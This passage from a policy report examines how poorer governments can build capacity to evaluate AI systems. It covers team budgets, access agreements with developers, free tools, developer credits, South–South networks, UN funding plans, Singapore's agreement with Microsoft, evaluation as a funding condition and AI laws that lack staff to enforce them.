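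A government that hires an evaluation team still needs developers to cooperate. The American institute has tested unreleased models on a budget of at most $10 million a year. Canada's institute has an average annual budget of C$10 million, but there is no documented case of it running a model in the Network's joint exercises. The two budgets aren't strictly comparable, because the American institute can draw on the rest of NIST and the Canadian one on other public research bodies. The American institute also has the leading developers in its own country, while a poorer government with the same budget would have to persuade a foreign company to cooperate.

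A government should therefore get a written access agreement before it hires 25 specialists. Without one, the team could work properly only on open-weight models, many of which other institutes already test and report on for free. A second opinion on those models would have some value, but test attacks on copies of local systems that no foreign institute will examine would be more useful. Two or three more specialists on the application team could do much of this work for a few hundred thousand dollars, and the government could put any remaining money into a shared regional evaluator.

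### Should the money go to clinics or regulators instead?

Even the reading desk's $200,000 could instead pay for five or six nurses or data protection inspectors, at the assumed $35,000 each. The frontier team would cost as much as almost 230 of them. For a country with a shortage of nurses, that is close to a decisive argument against the frontier team, since most of its findings would be about dangers the government can't prevent at source.

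Whether the desk is worth funding depends on how much AI the government buys. If ministries spend $10 million a year on AI products, the desk pays for itself by improving the value of those purchases by 2%, for example by stopping one bad $200,000 contract. If they spend $500,000, it would have to improve their value by 40%, which is implausible. The desk could also prevent physical harm, since one contract could expose thousands of patients to wrong doses, but this benefit is small in a country whose hospitals use hardly any AI.

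Taking the money from the data protection regulator would be a particularly bad way to fund testing. In many countries that regulator can demand records and order an organisation to stop using data unlawfully, whereas an evaluation team can only advise. The team also needs a regulator to decide whether it may use patient notes. It would make more sense to place the team inside the data protection or medical device regulator, where it could share lawyers and offices and give its findings to people with the power to act on them. The regulator's managers might move the specialists to other work in a busy month, so the budget should name their posts.

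A country that can't justify even a desk could train one procurement officer or device inspector to spend a day a week on AI. At a specialist's salary, that would cost about $12,000 a year. That person could read the system card, search for tests by foreign institutes and refuse to renew a contract until the supplier answered questions. They would miss things that a proper team would catch, but $12,000 may be the right amount to spend in a country with three or four AI products in its hospitals.

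## Which capacity-building proposals would reduce dependence?

Governments, foundations and AI companies offer poorer states free testing software, courses, credits for using models and places in new networks. This help reduces dependence only if a state can keep testing after the provider leaves. People who work on the problem disagree about what holds poorer states back, and so about what to offer them.

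### Skills, money or control?

The most common explanation for dependence is that poorer states lack skilled people and equipment. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's February 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, discusses this explanation at the greatest length. Many of the 20 practitioners interviewed for the report, who worked in Africa, Asia and Latin America, called the shortage of computing power a major obstacle. Participants at a March 2026 workshop described by AFD, the French development agency, listed similar shortages. If this explanation is right, donors should pay for training, computers and local test data.

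Dias compares initial trust and safety budgets of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with $36.5 million for Canada's institute in 2025. This comparison is unreliable because the Canadian figure is close to the institute's entire five-year budget of C$50 million.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for Eticas, argue that firms and universities will learn to test AI once somebody requires the tests and pays for them, so they propose writing evaluation into grants, loans and contracts. Dias's interviews partly support their argument. One practitioner told her that the companies testing AI in the Global South are mainly those with international clients, and that rules such as the EU's AI Act drive their interest in testing. The two reports aren't fully independent, since Galdon Clavell contributed to Dias's.

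Adan and colleagues think control matters more than access, so they propose changing the terms on which African evaluators get models and computing, rather than offering more on the same terms.

Each explanation fits some cases. Suppose the health ministry wants to test its assistant's dosing advice in Kiswahili every year. If nobody in the country knows how, training would help. If a local university knows how but has no contract, the ministry needs money to pay it. If the university relies on free credits that the developer may not renew, it needs better terms. Money is probably the most common obstacle for finished products like this one, because the software is free and running the models costs little. Control matters most for frontier risks, because training can't get a ministry access to an unreleased model.

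### What the main offers provide

| Offer | What does the state get? | For how long? | Who can end it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free testing software | Tools and public test sets | Indefinitely, once downloaded | Nobody, though updates may stop | Operating |
| Courses | Skills | While trained staff stay | Staff who leave | Operating |
| Staff exchanges | Experience and contacts | The length of the placement | Either employer | Possible under the UK–Australia agreement |
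| Developers' credits | Free use of models | Usually one project or a fixed sum | The developer | Operating |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Shared benchmarks and evidence | Not stated | Its members and funders | Launched in February; first safety report planned for 2027 |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Help with computing, skills, data and models | Not stated | Its contributors | Not yet running in February; no sum given |
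| Singapore's agreement with Microsoft | Jointly developed tests | Not reported | Either side | Signed in June |
| Evaluation as a funding condition | Paid tests of funded projects | The life of the project | The funder | A proposal |

### Free tools, courses and exchanges

Free software is the safest offer to accept, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Free resources include the testing tools Inspect from UK AISI, Moonshot from Singapore and Petri from Anthropic, as well as UK AISI's Engineering Playbook. None of these supplies local knowledge, which usually takes the longest to add. For example, BBQ, a set of questions for detecting bias, covers race, religion and disability but not caste. Dias reports that before evaluators could test a model with a version adapted for India, they had to check every question template, hire people to judge whether each one made sense locally,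 translate the set into seven languages, have translators correct the result and devise new scoring measures.

Large tests also cost money to run, even with free software. HELM, a Stanford University framework, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. The closed models cost $38,001 in fees, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processor time, which would cost another $39,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A ministry comparing two assistants on one task would spend far less.

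Courses can teach officials to interpret foreign evaluations more easily than they can teach them to run their own. AI Safety Asia, a training organisation, gave Indonesian officials either two days on AI safety and governance or four days on putting policy into practice. Dias doesn't report what the officials learned to do. In four days, they might learn which questions to ask about a British cyber test, but they would need more training to run one.

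Longer placements would teach more. Dias recommends that richer countries lend experts to poorer ones, which lets one visitor train several people in their own country. Officials sent abroad get deeper practice, but security rules may keep them away from the most useful work, and once trained they may take better-paid jobs instead of coming home. A government could reduce both risks by sending two people for a few months to work on a test they will repeat at home.

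### Credits that run out

Developers' credits are useful for a single study. Masakhane used them to build AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, along with a smaller version that other teams can run more cheaply. Both benchmarks remain useful after the credits expire, but a team needs new money to test the next model.

The terms of access programmes make long-term research difficult to plan. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes behind their African projects and found none that renewed long-term access automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic tie research credits to a project, and the researcher must apply again. Amazon's research credits run for 12 months. None of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish, so a team can't easily tell whether a critical paper would cause trouble. Grants can have better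 terms. For example, the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, requires open data and public results.

Even a refusal for an ordinary reason, such as a smaller budget, could discourage criticism, because a team that had just published an embarrassing result would wonder whether the result had caused the refusal. There is no documented case of this among the African projects.

Credits for running services create more dependence than credits for tests. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that will provide grants, credits and technical support for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that it will fund real services, but worry that many of them will run on one company's model, that the same company will develop the benchmarks, and that the subsidy will eventually end. They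 suggest paying for independent evaluation and for tests that work on any model. A ministry could use such tests to check, before the credits ran out, whether a cheaper replacement was good enough.

### Cooperation among developing countries

Research groups from India, Africa and Brazil launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and a study of how well AI tools serve doctors.

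At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why such benchmarks need local speakers. In some local languages, she said, the words for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translate as "thrown away water". An assistant that took the phrase literally could miss that the woman was in labour. Once a network adds such phrases to a shared test, every ministry whose patients use them can benefit, whichever model its hospitals buy.

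The network hasn't had time to show results on this scale. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), by about June the network had announced a Global South AI Safety Report and asked the UN's Global Dialogue to support independent evaluation capacity. The report, with a first edition planned before the 2027 summit in Switzerland, will cover how people use AI, what harms follow and where existing safety frameworks fall short. It could help the ministry choose what to test, but it wouldn't replace a test of the ministry's own product.

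The network's founders gave no budget at the launch, though at least one of them, the Global Center on AI Governance, has longer-term funding. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a multi-year grant, with Canadian and British support, to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The grant belongs to a five-year programme, but IDRC's *AI and digital governance* describes an active project under the same programme that lasts only 12 months and has C$134,000. The Global Center also lists policy work with Google and Meta. If it wanted to test those companies' models, it would need funding that they couldn't withdraw.

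Another founder, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including African, Chinese and UN initiatives, and called for them to coordinate. A small ministry with two specialists can't spare them for the meetings of four networks.

Earlier cooperation between developing countries had mixed results. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes how Brazil's agricultural research agency shared tropical farming methods with African countries. Yields improved in some regions, but some methods damaged soil and strained water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water. India's Pan-African e-Network, which linked African institutions with Indian universities and hospitals, had moderate success but suffered delays and confusion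 over responsibilities. Brazil's experience suggests that even methods from another developing country need local people who can adapt them, so a Kenyan team would need to adapt an Indian medical test, not just translate it.

Southern African states can already share some computing. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing gives access to researchers across the region, including those in countries that couldn't afford their own facility. A university in Zambia or Malawi could ask to use it to test an open-weight model. South Africa could end this access, but it has no product to protect, and the university could take its test data elsewhere. In India's public pool of about 18,000 processors, private companies own the machines and the government decides who may use them and at what price. This scheme is harder to copy because few poorer governments have India's budget or bargaining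 power.

### UN plans

The UN's Global Fund for AI is meant to give every country a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models. Dias described the UN as still launching the fund in February 2026 and did not say how much money it would have. She wants AI assurance, her term for assessing and communicating whether AI is trustworthy, to be one of the fund's core purposes. Unless part of the money is reserved for testing, governments might spend it all on computers for building AI products, which are easier to show to voters.

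*Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a proposal from Oxford, describes how a fund for AI capacity could give countries more certainty. Donors would replenish the fund every three to five years, and it would hold enough cash to cover 12 months of planned payments. Each country would prepare its own investment plan, and outside money would speed up that plan without replacing domestic spending. The cash reserve would be especially useful to a testing team, which can lose its staff within months if a grant is late.

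Several other UN efforts, including the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, mainly offer advice and contacts. The UN University's AI network has 124 members from 36 countries, 72% of them from the Global South, according to UNU's *From Vision to Action*. These are good places for officials to find partners, but a ministry would still need someone else to pay for its tests.

### Singapore's agreement with Microsoft

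A small state can also negotiate directly with a company. On June 12, 2026, Singapore's IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the two will develop ways to test models, including how safely they work in different languages, and share good practices. Singapore wanted to explore ways to get access to frontier models, but the reported terms don't guarantee access to any particular model, or to any model before release.

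Microsoft is an unusual partner. It has its own models, but IMDA acknowledged that it isn't a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, which could make it easier for Singapore to run the same test on several companies' models. But an agreement with Microsoft doesn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to show Singapore an unreleased model or remove its safeguards. The American government could also still restrict access, as it did that month with Anthropic's models.

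Singapore's agreement with Microsoft is therefore more likely to improve its methods than to give it control over access. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes, so Singapore may also find it easier to compare its work with theirs. A poorer state that offers language testing in return for a similar agreement should ask for it to specify the models covered, the form of access, a minimum period, notice before access ends and the right to publish. Kenya could ask Anthropic for the same terms.

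### Should funders require independent evaluation?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks, foundations and other funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development is $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Under their proposal, systems with more power over people would get closer scrutiny. The project's budget would pay for the evaluation, and the contract would commit the parties in advance to publishing the results, whatever they were.

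Two percent of this money would come to between $7 million and $12 million a year, enough for 11 to 18 application-testing teams at the earlier estimate of $652,000 each. A hospital system with a $5 million development loan could spend 3% of it, or $150,000, on tests, which is more than the estimate's average of about $109,000 per product.

Evidence from other fields suggests that conditions can change behaviour. After medical journals began in 2005 to publish only registered clinical trials, registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Research funders that required free public access to papers got more than 80% compliance once they made grant payments conditional on it. But when New York City required employers to commission yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms, fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the law's design.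 The low publication rate also weakens their claim that demand creates capacity, except where somebody checks compliance and withholds money.

The closest trial of this idea in AI is a German-funded programme that assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific between 2022 and 2026. By Eticas's own account, the assessments found practical risks in every system. For example, the assessors of a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' personal details before publication. Eticas published the method for others to use, but it doesn't say how many recommendations the teams carried out or show that local organisations went on to run assessments without Eticas.

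That gap supports the main objection to funding conditions, that they could replace one outside authority with another. A bank in Washington might choose a European auditor, who would apply a European checklist to a Ugandan system and leave. The ministry would depend less on the developer's word but would have a new foreign supervisor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise the danger of importing Northern terms under a new name, and say that evaluators must come from the regions where the systems run.

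Funders could write contracts that let the ministry choose the evaluator from several qualified bodies and require a local university or firm to lead the work and keep the test cases and code. The funder would pay the evaluator's fee into a separate account at the start, so that nobody could stop the work after a bad early result. The contract would also need to protect publication, because a bank that has financed a system may not want its faults made public. An international funder prompted the Latin American child-welfare audit and helped Eticas get the data, but the report was never published.

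Even a well-designed condition would leave large gaps. It wouldn't cover an assistant that a hospital bought with its own money, and it would do little to reveal whether a new closed model could help an attacker. The funder could also lose interest in AI, but the local team would still keep its tests and experience, which is more than a year of credits usually provides.

### Laws that nobody can enforce

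A government could itself create demand by making evaluation compulsory. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, warn that several states are making promises they don't have the staff to keep. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the bodies, a data authority, to start with about a dozen officials from an existing department, most with no background in machine learning.

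Ghana and Rwanda have each promised a Responsible AI Office, but neither office was operating when Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026. Rwanda's policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. Rwanda had raised $1.2 million of that by 2023, but it approved the policy only that year, so the figure is weak evidence of its current funding. Despite the article's title, most of its examples are national policies or strategies rather than laws. The article's warning is still sound, because a patient who hears that AI in hospitals must pass an assessment may trust it more, even if nobody has done one.

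Rich states have the same trouble. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally named their enforcement bodies under the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. A poorer state that wrote a similar law could also face foreign pressure. Dias notes that the EU's rules drew tariff threats, which most developing economies would find harder to withstand.

Chowdhury and Das recommend that governments start now by building databases that can exchange information, giving one regulator ample funding and real authority, training officials before AI arrives, and writing rules for two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. A health ministry could start with a rule that covers only hospital software that recommends treatment. If suppliers paid the medical device regulator a fee with each application, the regulator could choose and pay a local tester without waiting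 for a donor.
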